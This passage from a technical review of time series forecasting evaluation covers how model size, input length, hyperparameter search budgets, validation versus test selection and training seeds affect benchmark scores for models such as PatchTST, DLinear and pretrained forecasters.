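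### Width, depth and overfitting

Researchers usually change a network's size by adjusting its width or depth. A standard Transformer layer of width D, with a feedforward part of width F, has about 4D² + 2DF weights. Doubling both widths quadruples the total number of weights across the layers, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

A network that is too small can't represent the pattern in the data, so adding weights at first lowers both training and test error. Beyond some size, the network starts to fit noise, so training error keeps falling while test error rises. This happens at a smaller model size on ETTh1, whose training set has 60,480 values (8,640 hours of seven series). A PatchTST of width 128 with 336 input steps and a horizon of 720 has about 4.3 million weights, or about 70 per training value. Dropout and early stopping limit how much noise a network fits, so overfitting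 doesn't begin at a fixed ratio of weights to values.

In sweeps over width, error falls and then rises on only some datasets. *MoHETS* (2026), which introduces a forecaster that combines several kinds of specialised subnetworks, tests widths of 64, 128, 256 and 384. On ETTm1 and ETTm2, the MSE falls up to 256 and rises slightly at 384. On Weather and Electricity, which have more data, it keeps falling up to 384. The sweep leaves out ETTh1 and ETTh2, where the rise should be clearest, because of the risk of overfitting. It also leaves out Traffic, where the gains might last longest, because of hardware limits.

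The best size for the Weather and Electricity datasets depends on the model. In *A Unified Frequency Domain Decomposition Framework* (2025), the frequency-based model FIRE stops improving on both datasets as its width or depth grows, and may get slightly worse.

The learning rate can distort comparisons between model sizes. *Toto 2.0* (2026), which presents a family of pretrained forecasters, notes that the best learning rate can shift tenfold between widths. If a sweep uses one rate throughout, a wide network may score badly because its rate is wrong, even if it has enough data. The width and depth sweeps in *LagNet* (2026) use one seed and the same optimisation settings at every size, so small differences could come from the seed or the learning rate.

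In the largest sweep, *The Few Govern the Many*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of each of two model families on eight separate datasets, with 336 input steps and a horizon of 96. One family is a Transformer trained from scratch, with 85 million to 1.73 billion parameters. The other adapts a pretrained language model and trains only a small part of it. Larger models rarely had lower errors in either family. They then varied the share of training data from 20% to 100%. More data helped both small and large models, but the large ones still had no consistent advantage.

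Even the smallest Transformer trained from scratch has more than 1,000 weights per training value on ETTh1. The experiment therefore starts with a model far larger than most benchmark models, so it can't show the size at which error first stops falling. Depth and width also increase together between the second and third sizes, from 12 layers of width 768 to 28 layers of width 1,024.

Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of depth more directly. They removed most of the layers from three forecasters built on language models and retrained what was left. The scores are averages over five datasets and four horizons.

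| Mean MSE | FSCA | CALF | OFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.336 | 0.352 | 0.348 |
| Layers chosen by importance | 0.323 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| Same number of layers, chosen at random | 0.330 | 0.358 | 0.343 |

Even a random choice of layers beats the full model in two of three cases. If each of the 20 cells had an independent seed spread of 0.005, their average would have a spread of about 0.001, so gaps of 0.005 or 0.006 are probably too large to be seed noise alone.

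### Why a best input length exists

*Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory that treats data, model size and input length L together. The theory centres on the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent values needed to describe an input window. This dimension grows with L but can be much smaller than L, because neighbouring values in a series are similar.

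The theory assumes that some directions of variation matter much more than others. If the directions are sorted by importance, the variance of the i-th is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. It also assumes that the model divides the space of possible inputs into N regions and makes a linear forecast in each, so N stands for model size. With D training examples, and enough of them in each region, the expected error is approximately

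a / ((α − 1) · d^(α−1)) + b · d² · N^(−4/d) + c · N · d / D + constant

where a, b and c are positive numbers that depend on the data and the horizon.

The first term is the error due to missing history. It is the sum of the variances of all directions after the d-th, which an input with d dimensions leaves out. It always falls as the input gets longer.

The second term is the error that comes from a model being too small. Dividing a d-dimensional unit cube into N equal regions gives each a side of N^(−1/d). With 16 regions, the side is 0.25 in two dimensions but 0.87 in twenty, so the same model divides a longer input much more coarsely. When the true relationship is curved, a linear forecast within a region has an error proportional to the square of the region's side. The MSE squares this error, which gives the fourth power in the formula.

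The third term comes from noise in the training data. Each region has about D/N examples for estimating d coefficients, and the estimation error grows with the number of coefficients per example. A longer input or a larger model therefore increases this term, and more data reduces it.

For a model large enough that the second term hardly matters, setting the derivative of the other two to zero gives the best dimension:

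d* = (a · D / (c · N))^(1/α)

Suppose α is 1.5 and both a and c are 1. The next table gives the sum of the first and third terms.

| Intrinsic dimension d | 1,000 examples per region | 8,000 examples per region |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.425 | 0.403 |
| 100 | **0.300** | 0.213 |
| 400 | 0.500 | **0.150** |
| 1,600 | 1.650 | 0.250 |

Eight times as much data quadruples the best dimension, from 100 to 400. Making the model eight times as large with the same data has the opposite effect, because it divides the examples among more regions. For a small model, however, the best length depends on the balance between missing history and coarse regions, and it changes little with model size or the amount of data.

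When data are very scarce, the model memorises its training examples, and its forecast for a new window is in effect the outcome of the most similar training window. The theory therefore replaces the second and third terms with an error proportional to d · D^(−2/d), derived from the distance between the two windows. The best dimension then grows only like ln D / ln ln D, so going from 1,000 to 8,000 examples raises it by about 15%.

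Because the windows overlap, Shi and colleagues use D/(NL) as a rough guide to which case applies. With 336 input steps and a horizon of 192, ETTh1 has 8,113 training windows per series, but D/L is only 24.

### What the experiments tested

Shi and colleagues fixed the horizon at 192 steps and used eight datasets. Their main models were NLinear (one linear layer with normalisation), a feedforward network, iTransformer and the convolutional ModernTCN. They trained three times on each of the smaller datasets and once on Traffic and Electricity.

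Each amount of training data had a best input length, and that length grew with the amount of data. Results from the linear model also supported the prediction about α. The variances fall off faster on Exchange than on ETTh1, and the best length was below 30 steps with all of Exchange's training data but above 300 with only 11% of ETTh1's.

The next experiment varied width and input length together. On ETTh1, wider versions of the feedforward network had lower errors, and the best input length hardly changed, as predicted for small models. On ETTh1 and Weather, some wider versions of ModernTCN did worse than narrower ones and had a shorter best input length, as predicted for large models.

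These results support the direction of the effects, but not the formula's exact values. Nobody can calculate N from a network's width, and a, b and c are unknown for real datasets. Shi and colleagues also point out a gap in the theory. In theory, if a model had unlimited data and divided the input space in the best possible way, its error would keep falling as input length grew, but their experiments still found a best length. They suggest that real architectures don't find the ideal division.

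Drift is a different explanation for why a particular input length works best. In tests on ETTh1, ETTm2 and Exchange at a horizon of 96, Majeedi and colleagues found that DeepEDM's error fell as the input grew to about 512 steps and then rose. They attribute the rise to old values that no longer resemble recent ones. If they are right, a larger training set from the same period wouldn't make long inputs much more useful.

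Shi and colleagues reduced the training data by keeping only its earliest part, so adding data also brought the training period closer to the test period. Their experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of having more data from the effect of having more recent data. To check whether timing mattered, they trained NLinear on 10% slices from four different parts of the Weather training set. The average MSEs were all between 0.221 and 0.223, so timing hardly mattered there. But Weather scores also vary little between seeds, and the ETT datasets may be more sensitive to timing.

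In another experiment, they compressed 336 input steps into fewer values before passing them to a feedforward network. On Weather, this lowered the error. The compressed input still covered the same time span, so the age of the data can't explain the improvement. The best number of values grew with the amount of training data. On Traffic, which has more training data, compression raised the error.

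### Whether a longer horizon needs a longer input

These experiments used a fixed horizon, and Shi and colleagues leave the horizon's effect on the best input length to future work. Their formula seems to predict that long horizons favour short inputs, because c, the noise in the targets, grows with the horizon. But the quantity a, which they treat as fixed, may also change with the horizon.

Later results are mixed on whether longer inputs help more at longer horizons. In the search by Abdelmalak and colleagues, which tested inputs of up to 720 steps, long inputs were best more often at the longest horizon than at shorter ones. Cheng and colleagues tested inputs of up to 1,440 steps on ETTh1. At a horizon of 96, the errors of DLinear, PatchTST and their own model, SACQ, levelled off after 336 to 512 input steps. At a horizon of 720, the errors of DLinear and PatchTST rose sharply at the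 longest inputs.

With 1,440 input steps and a horizon of 720, DLinear has 2,075,040 parameters, while ETTh1's training set holds only four non-overlapping windows. Overfitting probably contributes to the error, but the parameter count can't fully explain it. SACQ replaces PatchTST's output layer with a first stage of about the same size and adds attention layers, yet its error stayed stable when Cheng and colleagues trained it with a loss that gives less weight to extreme errors.

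There is little evidence for tuned linear models. *vLinear* (2026) reports that forecasts from a model built from linear layers improve steadily as the input grows from 48 to 720 steps, but only at a horizon of 96. This is consistent with DLinear, which also performs better with long inputs, but it doesn't show how the best input length changes with the horizon.

The large-model prediction may not hold for pretrained forecasters. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the useful input length for these models grows slightly with model size.

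### Memory limits on the search

Longer inputs and wider networks both use more memory, so lengthening the input leaves less room for widening the network. PatchTST's attention compares every patch with every other, so each table of attention weights is 56 times as large with 720 input steps (90 patches) as with 96 (12 patches). On Electricity, a batch of 32 windows contains 10,272 single-series inputs. With 16 attention heads and 32-bit numbers, the attention weights of one layer take up 0.09 GB at 96 input steps and 5.3 GB at 720, unless the code avoids storing them.

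TimeMixer can also run out of memory, although it has no attention. Brigato and colleagues searched over five models and capped TimeMixer at a width of 128 and three layers, while the other four could have widths up to 512. With 720 input steps, a wider TimeMixer needed more than 49 GB of memory. The cap applied at every input length, so the search also excluded wide versions with short inputs, which would have needed less.

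Brigato and colleagues think the cap is unlikely to matter, because TimeMixer's developers found their best settings within it. This argument is reasonable for the standard benchmarks but weaker for the seven larger datasets that Brigato and colleagues added, where extra width is more likely to help.

### Three ways of matching models by size

Models can rank differently by parameter count, computation and memory use. Lin and colleagues measured all three on Electricity at a horizon of 720, using the input length from each model's own paper. They counted computation in multiply-accumulate operations, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition.

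| Model | Parameters | Multiply-accumulate operations | Peak training memory | Time per epoch | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 17.98 million | 4.41 billion | 1.10 GB | 239 s | 0.246 |
| PatchTST | 6.31 million | 11.21 billion | 10.88 GB | 290 s | 0.197 |
| DLinear | 485,300 | 156 million | 0.12 GB | 25 s | 0.203 |
| FITS | 10,500 | 80 million | 0.50 GB | 35 s | 0.205 |
| SparseTSF | 925 | 13 million | 0.13 GB | 31 s | 0.203 |

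Comparing models with equal parameter counts shows which architecture forecasts best with a given number of weights, which matters when a model has to fit on a small device. Matching parameters doesn't equalise the computing resources they need. PatchTST has about a third of FEDformer's parameters but needs ten times the memory. Models matched at one input length may also not match at another, since DLinear's parameter count grows much faster with input length than iTransformer's. DLinear has no width to adjust, so the other model has to be resized to match it. For forecasters built on language models, researchers also need to say which weights they count. When Qiu and colleagues increased theirs from 6 to 12 layers, trainable parameters rose only from 3.92 to 3.93 million, because nearly all the added weights were frozen.

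Comparing models at equal compute shows which one forecasts best for a fixed amount of training time or hardware. One epoch of PatchTST takes as long as about nine of SparseTSF, so someone with a fixed amount of training time could try about nine settings of SparseTSF for each one of PatchTST. Operation counts are only a rough guide to training time. SparseTSF needs about a twelfth of DLinear's operations but takes slightly longer per epoch. Measured time, however, depends on the hardware and on how well the code uses it.

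Someone with enough memory and time wants to know which model forecasts best when each has the size that best suits the data. On Electricity, such a user may prefer PatchTST, which leads SparseTSF by 0.006 but has about 6,800 times as many parameters. The search for the best size has to vary size and input length together, because a width that works at 96 steps may be too large at 720. Sun and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both recommend comparing models each at its own best input length, and the same reasoning applies to size.

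When Brigato and colleagues tuned input length, width and depth for each model, the differences between architectures nearly disappeared. By mean MSE, the average ranks over 14 datasets were 2.93 each for PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer, 3.00 for TimeMixer and 3.21 for DLinear. Five equally good models would each average 3. TimeMixer's search had a lower maximum model size, so if it did best at the largest width allowed, a wider version might do better still.

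## Choosing the settings: search budgets, validation data and test data

To compare models at their own best input length and size, researchers have to search for those settings, and that search is noisy too. Its result depends on how many settings they try, how many times they train the model with each one, and which data they use to choose the best. Any of these choices can change a model's score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

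### From a sweep to one number

A search starts with a list of candidate settings, such as five input lengths, four learning rates and six widths. Researchers sample combinations of these settings, train one model with each, and select the combination with the lowest validation error. They then retrain with that combination using new seeds and report the test error of the new runs. *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models* (2025), for instance, defines the best model as the one with the lowest validation MSE.

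Each trial requires training a network, so many searches drop weak candidates early. Successive halving, a common method, trains many configurations briefly and then trains only the best for longer. In *AnchorMTS* (2026), a forecaster that combines several representations of the same series, one such search trains 12 configurations for one epoch, four for three epochs and two for eight. This saves a lot of time but favours settings that learn quickly, so it can discard a low learning rate that looks bad after one epoch but would have given the best model after twenty.

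The search score is the winning trial's error during the search. It is easy to confuse with the retrained score, which is the mean error of new runs with the same settings. The search score is usually lower, for a purely statistical reason.

### Why the winning trial looks too good

Suppose the true mean errors of a model's possible configurations are normally distributed around m = 0.430 with a standard deviation of τ = 0.008. Each trial is a single run, which adds seed noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.006. The scores in the search therefore have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²) = 0.010.

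The lowest of T scores is on average c(T) standard deviations below the mean, where c(T) is the same factor as for the best of several seeds. Only part of that distance is real. Differences between configurations account for τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 64% of the variance, so on average 64% of the winner's lead over the mean comes from its settings and 36% from luck. This gives

expected search score = m − c(T) · √(τ² + σ²)

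expected true error of the winner = m − c(T) · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

| Trials | Search score | True mean error of the winner | Difference due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4300 | 0.4300 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4184 | 0.4226 | 0.0042 |
| 20 | 0.4113 | 0.4180 | 0.0067 |
| 40 | 0.4084 | 0.4162 | 0.0078 |

With 40 trials, the search score is 0.0078 too low. Retraining the best-scoring settings with new seeds removes this bias, because the new runs were not selected for their scores.

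Retraining doesn't make up for an unequal search, though. In an example with two equally good models, one gets 40 trials and the other gets 5. The model with more trials leads by 0.010 in search score. After retraining it still leads by 0.0064, because a longer search does find better settings. The lead is real for these two configurations, but it isn't evidence that one architecture is better.

### One seed per trial

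Most searches train each configuration once, so mediocre settings can win through a lucky run. Using more seeds per configuration would reduce the effect of luck but leave fewer runs for testing other settings. The next table shows the expected true error of the selected configuration for three ways of dividing 40 runs between configurations and seeds. The right-hand column assumes much noisier training.

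| Use of 40 runs | Seed spread 0.006 | Seed spread 0.016 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 configurations, one seed each | 0.4162 | 0.4223 |
| 20 configurations, two seeds each | 0.4168 | 0.4214 |
| 10 configurations, four seeds each | 0.4185 | 0.4213 |

If scores vary less between seeds than between configurations, it's better to try more configurations with one seed each. Repeating each trial is worthwhile when the variation between seeds is twice as large as the variation between configurations. Searching with one seed per trial is therefore often sensible, as long as nobody reports the search score as the final result.

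The calculation assumes normally distributed noise, so it doesn't account for training runs that fail completely. If a high learning rate gives excellent results in two-thirds of runs and fails in the rest, a search with one seed per trial has a two-in-three chance of missing the failures.

Something like this may have happened in *TSPP*, an older benchmark (Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues, 2023). *TSPP* retrained its chosen configuration of DeepAR, a recurrent network, 64 times on Wikipedia page views. DeepAR's mean absolute error averaged 9,109 with a standard deviation of 47,456, while the other models averaged between 308 and 332. Its mean percentage error was in line with theirs, so a few enormous forecasts probably account for the difference.

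### Search scores and retrained scores in TSPP

Baczek and colleagues had far more computing power than most benchmark teams. They gave each combination of model and dataset a week on an eight-GPU machine (1,344 GPU-hours), then retrained the best configuration 64 or 256 times, depending on the dataset.

In an additional experiment on PEMS-BAY, which holds data from 325 traffic sensors in California, they searched for configurations at several input lengths and published the scores of the best ones. They warn that these scores are biased towards lower errors because training is random. To check this, they retrained one configuration of each model more than 100 times. The table gives the mean absolute error.

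| Model | Input length | Search score | Retrained mean | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 48 | 1.583 | 1.627 | 0.0453 |
| DeepAR | 48 | 1.666 | 1.685 | 0.0186 |
| MTGNN | 24 | 1.534 | 1.544 | 0.0058 |
| DCRNN | 48 | 1.512 | 1.530 | 0.0045 |
| N-BEATS | 288 | 1.740 | 1.739 | 0.0018 |
| N-HITS | 288 | 1.824 | 1.723 | 0.0016 |

Four of the six search scores were too low. The error was largest for TFT (a Transformer combined with a recurrent network), which also varies most between seeds. N-BEATS, which hardly varies, scored the same after retraining. Both results fit the formula. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, averaged 1.577 over its retrained models. TFT's search score is almost the same, but its retrained mean is clearly worse, so comparing one model's search score with another's retrained mean would have been misleading.

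Variation between seeds doesn't explain every difference in the table. DCRNN's search score is four seed spreads below its mean, which would be unusual even for the best of several hundred runs. N-HITS's search score is about 60 spreads above its mean. Its absolute error fell after retraining, but its root mean squared error rose from 3.994 to 4.109, so the two entries may describe different configurations.

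Retraining may also have left some bias. Baczek and colleagues' formula for the search objective takes the test data as an input and includes the validation data only for training and for deciding when to stop. If the search did choose settings by test error, retraining with new seeds would remove the advantage of a lucky seed but not the advantage of settings chosen to suit the test period.

### Unequal budgets

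The most common form of unequal search is to tune a new model and copy its competitors' scores from earlier papers. Choi, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting*. To tune their model, MARO, they ran 30 Optuna trials for every dataset and horizon, searching over the input length, learning rate, dropout and more than ten details of the architecture. They then evaluated each chosen configuration with three seeds. All the long-horizon baseline scores come from the paper on SRSNet, one of the competitors.

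Choi and colleagues took care over input length, choosing from 96, 336 and 512 steps as the SRSNet paper had done. But readers can't tell whether the other models' remaining settings were searched as thoroughly as MARO's. Averaged over the four ETT datasets, MARO's MSE is 0.329 and SRSNet's is 0.335. In the invented example above, running 30 trials instead of 5 would lower the error by about the same amount, 0.006. MARO's lead on Traffic, 0.372 against 0.391, is harder to attribute to a more extensive search.

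The search budget can also vary between cells in a single model's column of the results table. *AnchorMTS* typically tried six configurations per cell, but for 11 of its 24 cells it tried 24 configurations. If researchers run more trials for the cells where their model is behind, it will win more cells even if it is no better than its competitors.

Some papers now tune every model in the same search space. *MSAR* (2026) proposes a model that forecasts a series from coarse to fine time scales. It compares the model with five baselines, tuning all six over the same four input lengths and the same ranges of widths, depths and learning rates. MSAR has the lowest average MSE on three of the four ETT datasets, and DUET has the lowest on ETTh2.

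Equal search budgets are hard to define. A fixed number of GPU-hours, as in *TSPP*, allows fewer trials for slow models and long inputs. Baczek and colleagues note that the search might therefore miss the best configuration for long inputs. A fixed number of trials avoids this but covers a much larger share of the possible configurations for a simple model than for a complex one.

### Forty trials for every model

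Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) gave each model 40 Optuna trials in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, the preprint version of the three-seed comparison on 14 datasets discussed earlier. Training lasted at most 15 epochs, with a batch size of 8, and stopped after three epochs without improvement. Successive halving could end a weak trial after three epochs. They chose the configuration with the lowest validation error.

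The preprint's main text and appendix describe different search ranges. In the main text, input lengths range from 96 to 512 steps, learning rates go up to 0.1 and networks have up to five layers. The appendix, which is meant to give the exact values, lists input lengths of 96, 192, 336 and 720, learning rates up to 0.01 and at most four layers. The difference in input lengths matters because DLinear often does best with 720 steps.

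With the appendix's values, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer each have 4 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 384 possible configurations, so 40 trials cover at most about 10% of them. TimeMixer has 192 because its size limits are lower. DLinear has only 16, so 40 trials are enough to try them all. If a better search changed the results, it would probably help the larger models more.

Brigato and colleagues also checked whether the search gives the same result twice. For four models and ten datasets at a horizon of 96, they repeated the whole procedure, from the search to the final three runs. The two resulting MSEs were close in most cases. They mention two exceptions, PatchTST on BeijingAir and TimeXer on BenzeneConcentration, and conclude that the search is reliable and stable.

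The two exceptions look like configurations that sometimes fail to train. TimeXer's main result on BenzeneConcentration at this horizon has a three-run mean of 0.329 and a best run of 0.012, so at least one run had an error about 40 times that of the best. PatchTST on BeijingAir shows the same pattern. The two searches agree more closely when Brigato and colleagues plot only the best of the three runs, but this is partly because doing so leaves out the failures.

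The experiment is good evidence that 40 trials rarely lead to a terrible choice of settings. It can't show that the ranking of models is stable, because many of the gaps between these models are only about 0.005, and a difference that small between two searches would be invisible on a plot whose axes run from 0 to 2 or more. The experiment also leaves out TimeMixer, the model with the most serious training failure in the study.

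### Choosing on validation data or on test data

A configuration's error on one period of data can be split into its average error over all such periods, an amount specific to that period, and seed noise. Researchers who pick the configuration with the lowest validation error favour settings that happen to suit the validation period, which doesn't improve the test score. Picking by test error instead favours settings that happen to suit the test period. This makes the test score look better, and retraining the chosen configuration doesn't remove that advantage, however many times it is done.

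Choosing a model by its results on the test data can make it look much better than it is. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which presents an app for forecasting and statistical analysis, compares ten models with a simple benchmark (usually a random walk) on 59 series from the M4 competition. At a horizon of 12 steps, the best of the ten models on the test data beat the benchmark on 68% of the series, while the model chosen by cross-validation, without test data, beat it on only 36%. The improvement over the benchmark was significant on 3% of the series under the Reality Check, a statistical test that allows for having tried ten models.

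Sun and colleagues say that forecasting researchers commonly choose settings on test data, a practice they call "peeking". They find it in the papers on Informer, iTransformer and DUET, among others. To measure how peeking affects a ranking, they ran the same comparison with settings chosen on test data and with settings chosen on validation data.

#### The same models under two selection rules

Sun and colleagues compared DUET and iTransformer with their own model, SFNN (simple feedforward neural network). SFNN passes each series through a linear layer and then a few small nonlinear blocks, using the same weights for every series. It has three optional parts, one of which mixes information across series.

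They varied only the input length, with four or five candidates per dataset. All were multiples of the dataset's main period, such as 168, 336, 672 and 1,344 steps for hourly data. In each of the 28 cells, they marked the leader's advantage as significant if its p-value over ten runs was below 0.05.

| | SFNN | DUET | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells led, length chosen on test data | 19 | 6 | 3 |
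| of which significant | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Cells led, length chosen on validation data | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| of which significant | 23 | 1 | 1 |

The leader changed between the two rules in 10 of the 28 cells. In five of those, the lead was significant under both rules. The next table shows these five, with the lower MSE in bold. The rival is iTransformer on Traffic and DUET on the other datasets.

| Cell | SFNN, test choice | Rival, test choice | SFNN, validation choice | Rival, validation choice |
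|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1, 96 | 0.2790 | **0.2775** | **0.2790** | 0.2909 |
| ETTh2, 192 | 0.3368 | **0.3333** | **0.3588** | 0.3614 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.3983 | **0.3831** | **0.4057** | 0.4171 |
| Traffic, 336 | 0.3853 | **0.3835** | **0.3853** | 0.3891 |
| Solar power, 96 | **0.1537** | 0.1647 | 0.1758 | **0.1647** |

On ETTh2 at a horizon of 192, choosing the input length without the test data raises SFNN's MSE by 0.022 and DUET's by 0.028. The gap between the two models is about 0.003 whether or not the test data is used to choose the length. Picking a worse input length therefore raises the error by several times the difference that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

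The largest change is for iTransformer on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720. Its MSE rises by 42%, from 0.516 to 0.733, when the input length is chosen on the validation set. On the same dataset and horizon, DUET's MSE rises by 16% and SFNN's stays at 0.4355. The ETTh1 validation set contains only four non-overlapping 720-step targets, so it provides little evidence about which length to use.

Choosing the settings on validation data rather than test data raises the MSE by an average of 1.7% for SFNN, 3.3% for DUET and 3.0% for iTransformer across all 28 cells. Half of iTransformer's increase comes from that one ETTh1 cell.

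Choosing the input length with the lowest validation error also gave the lowest test error in 22 of 84 cases (26%), if identical entries in the two sets of results mean identical lengths. Picking a length at random would do so about 24% of the time. Many of the wrong choices raised the test error only slightly, because neighbouring lengths often have similar errors, but a single validation period seems to be a poor guide to the best length.

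#### What the reversals mean

Sun and colleagues interpret the second set of results as a sign that SFNN is more robust to its settings, which is plausible because its errors rise least. But they are testing their own model, and the validation rule applies only to the input length. Other choices, such as which of SFNN's optional parts to use on each dataset, may still reflect what worked on the test data.

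The significance tests also account only for training noise, which is tiny in most of these cells, so a gap of 0.002 can be highly significant. They don't account for the possibility that validation data from other months might have led to a different input length, so two opposite results can both have p-values below 5%.

A much larger experiment outside forecasting found that choosing settings on test data hardly affects rankings if everyone does it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image and three text classification tasks. For each of eight architectures per task, they ran a 30-trial search 30 times. Choosing settings on test data raised accuracy in every case, usually by less than the variation between repeated searches. Compared with tuning all the models on validation data, only 2 of 40 changed rank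 when all were tuned on test data, but 18 of 40 changed rank when one model was tuned on test data and its competitors on validation data.

The difference from Sun and colleagues' results probably comes from how the data are split. Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test examples at random from the same pool, so settings that suit one set tend to suit the other. In forecasting, the test set comes from a later period, which may behave differently. Fregonara and colleagues didn't test regression, but they cite earlier work suggesting that the problem may be worse there.

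However, their result for unequal treatment should carry over to forecasting. A model tuned on test data has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data, and researchers who copy baselines from other papers may mix the two without knowing it.

Choosing settings by test error can also be useful when it works against the researchers' own claim. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) tests a simple method, the period tile, with inputs of only 12 steps. It tries 24 configurations of PatchTST and 18 of iTransformer, and for each model reports the one with the lowest test error, labelled as an upper bound on what tuning could achieve. The tile still wins on all three datasets, by 12% to 54%. The selection favours the competitors, so it can't explain the win.

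### Rolling-origin validation

An unrepresentative validation period can lead to a poor choice of settings. Rolling-origin validation therefore uses several periods. It divides the data before the test set into K + 1 consecutive blocks. In round k, the model trains on the first k blocks and forecasts block k + 1. Researchers then choose the configuration with the lowest average error over the K rounds. Sun and colleagues, who call this out-of-sample K-fold cross-validation, consider it the most rigorous approach but too complex and resource-intensive for most researchers.

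ETTh1 has 16 months of data before the test set, which make four blocks of four months:

| Round | Training data | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | months 1–4 | months 5–8 |
| 2 | months 1–8 | months 9–12 |
| 3 | months 1–12 | months 13–16 |

The last round is the standard split. The other two add eight months of validation data, so the choice depends on a full year instead of four months, and on 12 separate 720-step targets instead of four. The three rounds train on 24 months of data in total instead of 12, so if training time is proportional to the amount of data, a trial takes twice as long. With K rounds, it takes (K + 1)/2 times as long as with the standard split.

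The early rounds will tend to favour shorter inputs than the final model needs, because they have less training data and Shi and colleagues found that the best input length grows with the amount of training data. Four months of hourly data, for example, yield only 817 training windows with an input length of 1,344 and a horizon of 720. Giving the later rounds more weight reduces this bias but also loses some of the benefit of having more periods.

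Other forecasting fields use similar methods. *NOMADD* (2026), which adapts models to drifting data, scores each configuration on the last three training periods, rebuilding the whole pipeline each time from earlier data only. The rebuild includes every preparatory step that learns from the data, because those steps would otherwise leak information from the future.

In economics, models are usually re-estimated during the test period. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) fixes the settings after validation but re-estimates the parameters at each forecast date with all the data available by then. It notes that validation and test accuracy usually stay close if there aren't too many settings to choose from and the economy doesn't change much. The standard benchmarks keep the weights fixed throughout the test period, so drift has more time to reduce accuracy.

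Another idea is to pick a validation period that resembles the test period. *Data-Driven Duration Management* (2026), on forecasting interest rates, uses the ten years to December 2014 for validation because they contain a similar mix of rising, falling and volatile rates to the ten years that follow. This should improve the choice of settings, but it relies on knowledge of the test period that a forecaster in 2014 would not have had.

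A compromise that takes less computation is to run the whole search on the standard split and test only a shortlist in the earlier rounds. With 40 trials on ETTh1, testing the best five configurations in the two earlier rounds would add 60 months of training data to the search's 480, an increase of 12.5%. This would miss settings that do well in most periods but badly in the last one, because they would not reach the shortlist.

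## Pretrained forecasters: one training run, many context lengths and sizes

Searching for settings requires training a model many times. This often takes too much computing for a pretrained forecaster, which learns once from a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones with fixed weights. *Toto 2.0* presents five such forecasters from Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems. The three largest each learned from 5.04 trillion data points. Training took days per model, so the developers searched for settings on a small model that trains in a few hours and reused the result at all five sizes.

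Pretraining changes how three arguments of the test error E(m, d, H, L, s, λ, r) are set. The user chooses the input length L when making a forecast, up to the model's limit, and can change it without retraining. The user chooses the model size s from the released checkpoints, which are saved sets of weights. A checkpoint's scores on every dataset depend on the same seed r.

Sharing a run across datasets affects how much noise an average score contains. Suppose that a new pretraining seed moves the error on each of K tasks with a spread of σ, and that these movements have a correlation of ρ between tasks. The spread of the average is then

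σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K )

When a separate model is trained on each dataset, the effects of the seed are nearly uncorrelated between tasks, so ρ is near zero. With σ at 1% and 97 tasks, the average then varies by only 0.1%. A pretrained model uses the same training run for every task, so its ρ may be higher, since an unlucky run could make it slightly worse everywhere. At a ρ of 0.2, the average varies by 0.46%, and adding more tasks hardly reduces this.

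### Pretraining, fine-tuning and sampling seeds

The pretraining seed works like the seed of any other training run, but measuring its effect requires repeating the whole pretraining, so most published scores come from a single run.

The fine-tuning seed matters when someone trains the released model further on their own series. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Google's TimesFM 2.5 with three seeds on each of 23 tasks. All three runs start from the same released weights, so any spread between them doesn't include variation from pretraining.

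Only models that draw random forecasts have a sampling seed. Sundial, for instance, turns random noise into a possible future and repeats this to produce a set of futures. If the point forecast is the mean of S independent draws, sampling adds 1/S of the variance of the predicted distribution to the expected squared error. That is 5% of the variance with 20 draws and 1% with 100. Over thousands of test windows, the differences between seeds mostly average out, so two sampling seeds give nearly the same score, but both scores include the extra error. Toto 2.0 outputs nine quantiles directly, so it has no sampling seed.

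### Three pretraining runs of TinyCast

*TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026) repeated the pretraining of a complete forecaster. TinyCast has only 146,505 parameters, and one run took 7.8 hours on eight graphics cards. The model finds the main periods of a series with a fixed calculation, so its weights can learn other patterns. It outputs nine quantiles.

The scores come from GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark for pretrained forecasters. Its 2024 paper, *GIFT-Eval*, lists 28 datasets with over 144,000 series from seven domains. These make 97 tasks, each combining one dataset, one sampling frequency and a short, medium or long horizon. Steinhauser divides a model's error on each task by that of a seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios. The point score uses the absolute error of the median forecast. The quantile score uses a loss that also penalises quantiles that are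 too high or too low.

The next table gives both scores for the three pretraining seeds. The scores for seeds 43 and 44 are calculated from the differences that Steinhauser reports.

| Pretraining seed | Point score | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (released model) | 0.7738 | 0.5454 |
| 43 | 0.7745 | 0.5436 |
| 44 | 0.7747 | 0.5432 |

Across the three models, the two scores have ranges of 0.0009 and 0.0022 and standard deviations of about 0.0005 and 0.0012. The released model is the best on one score and the worst on the other, so nobody seems to have chosen its seed for good scores.

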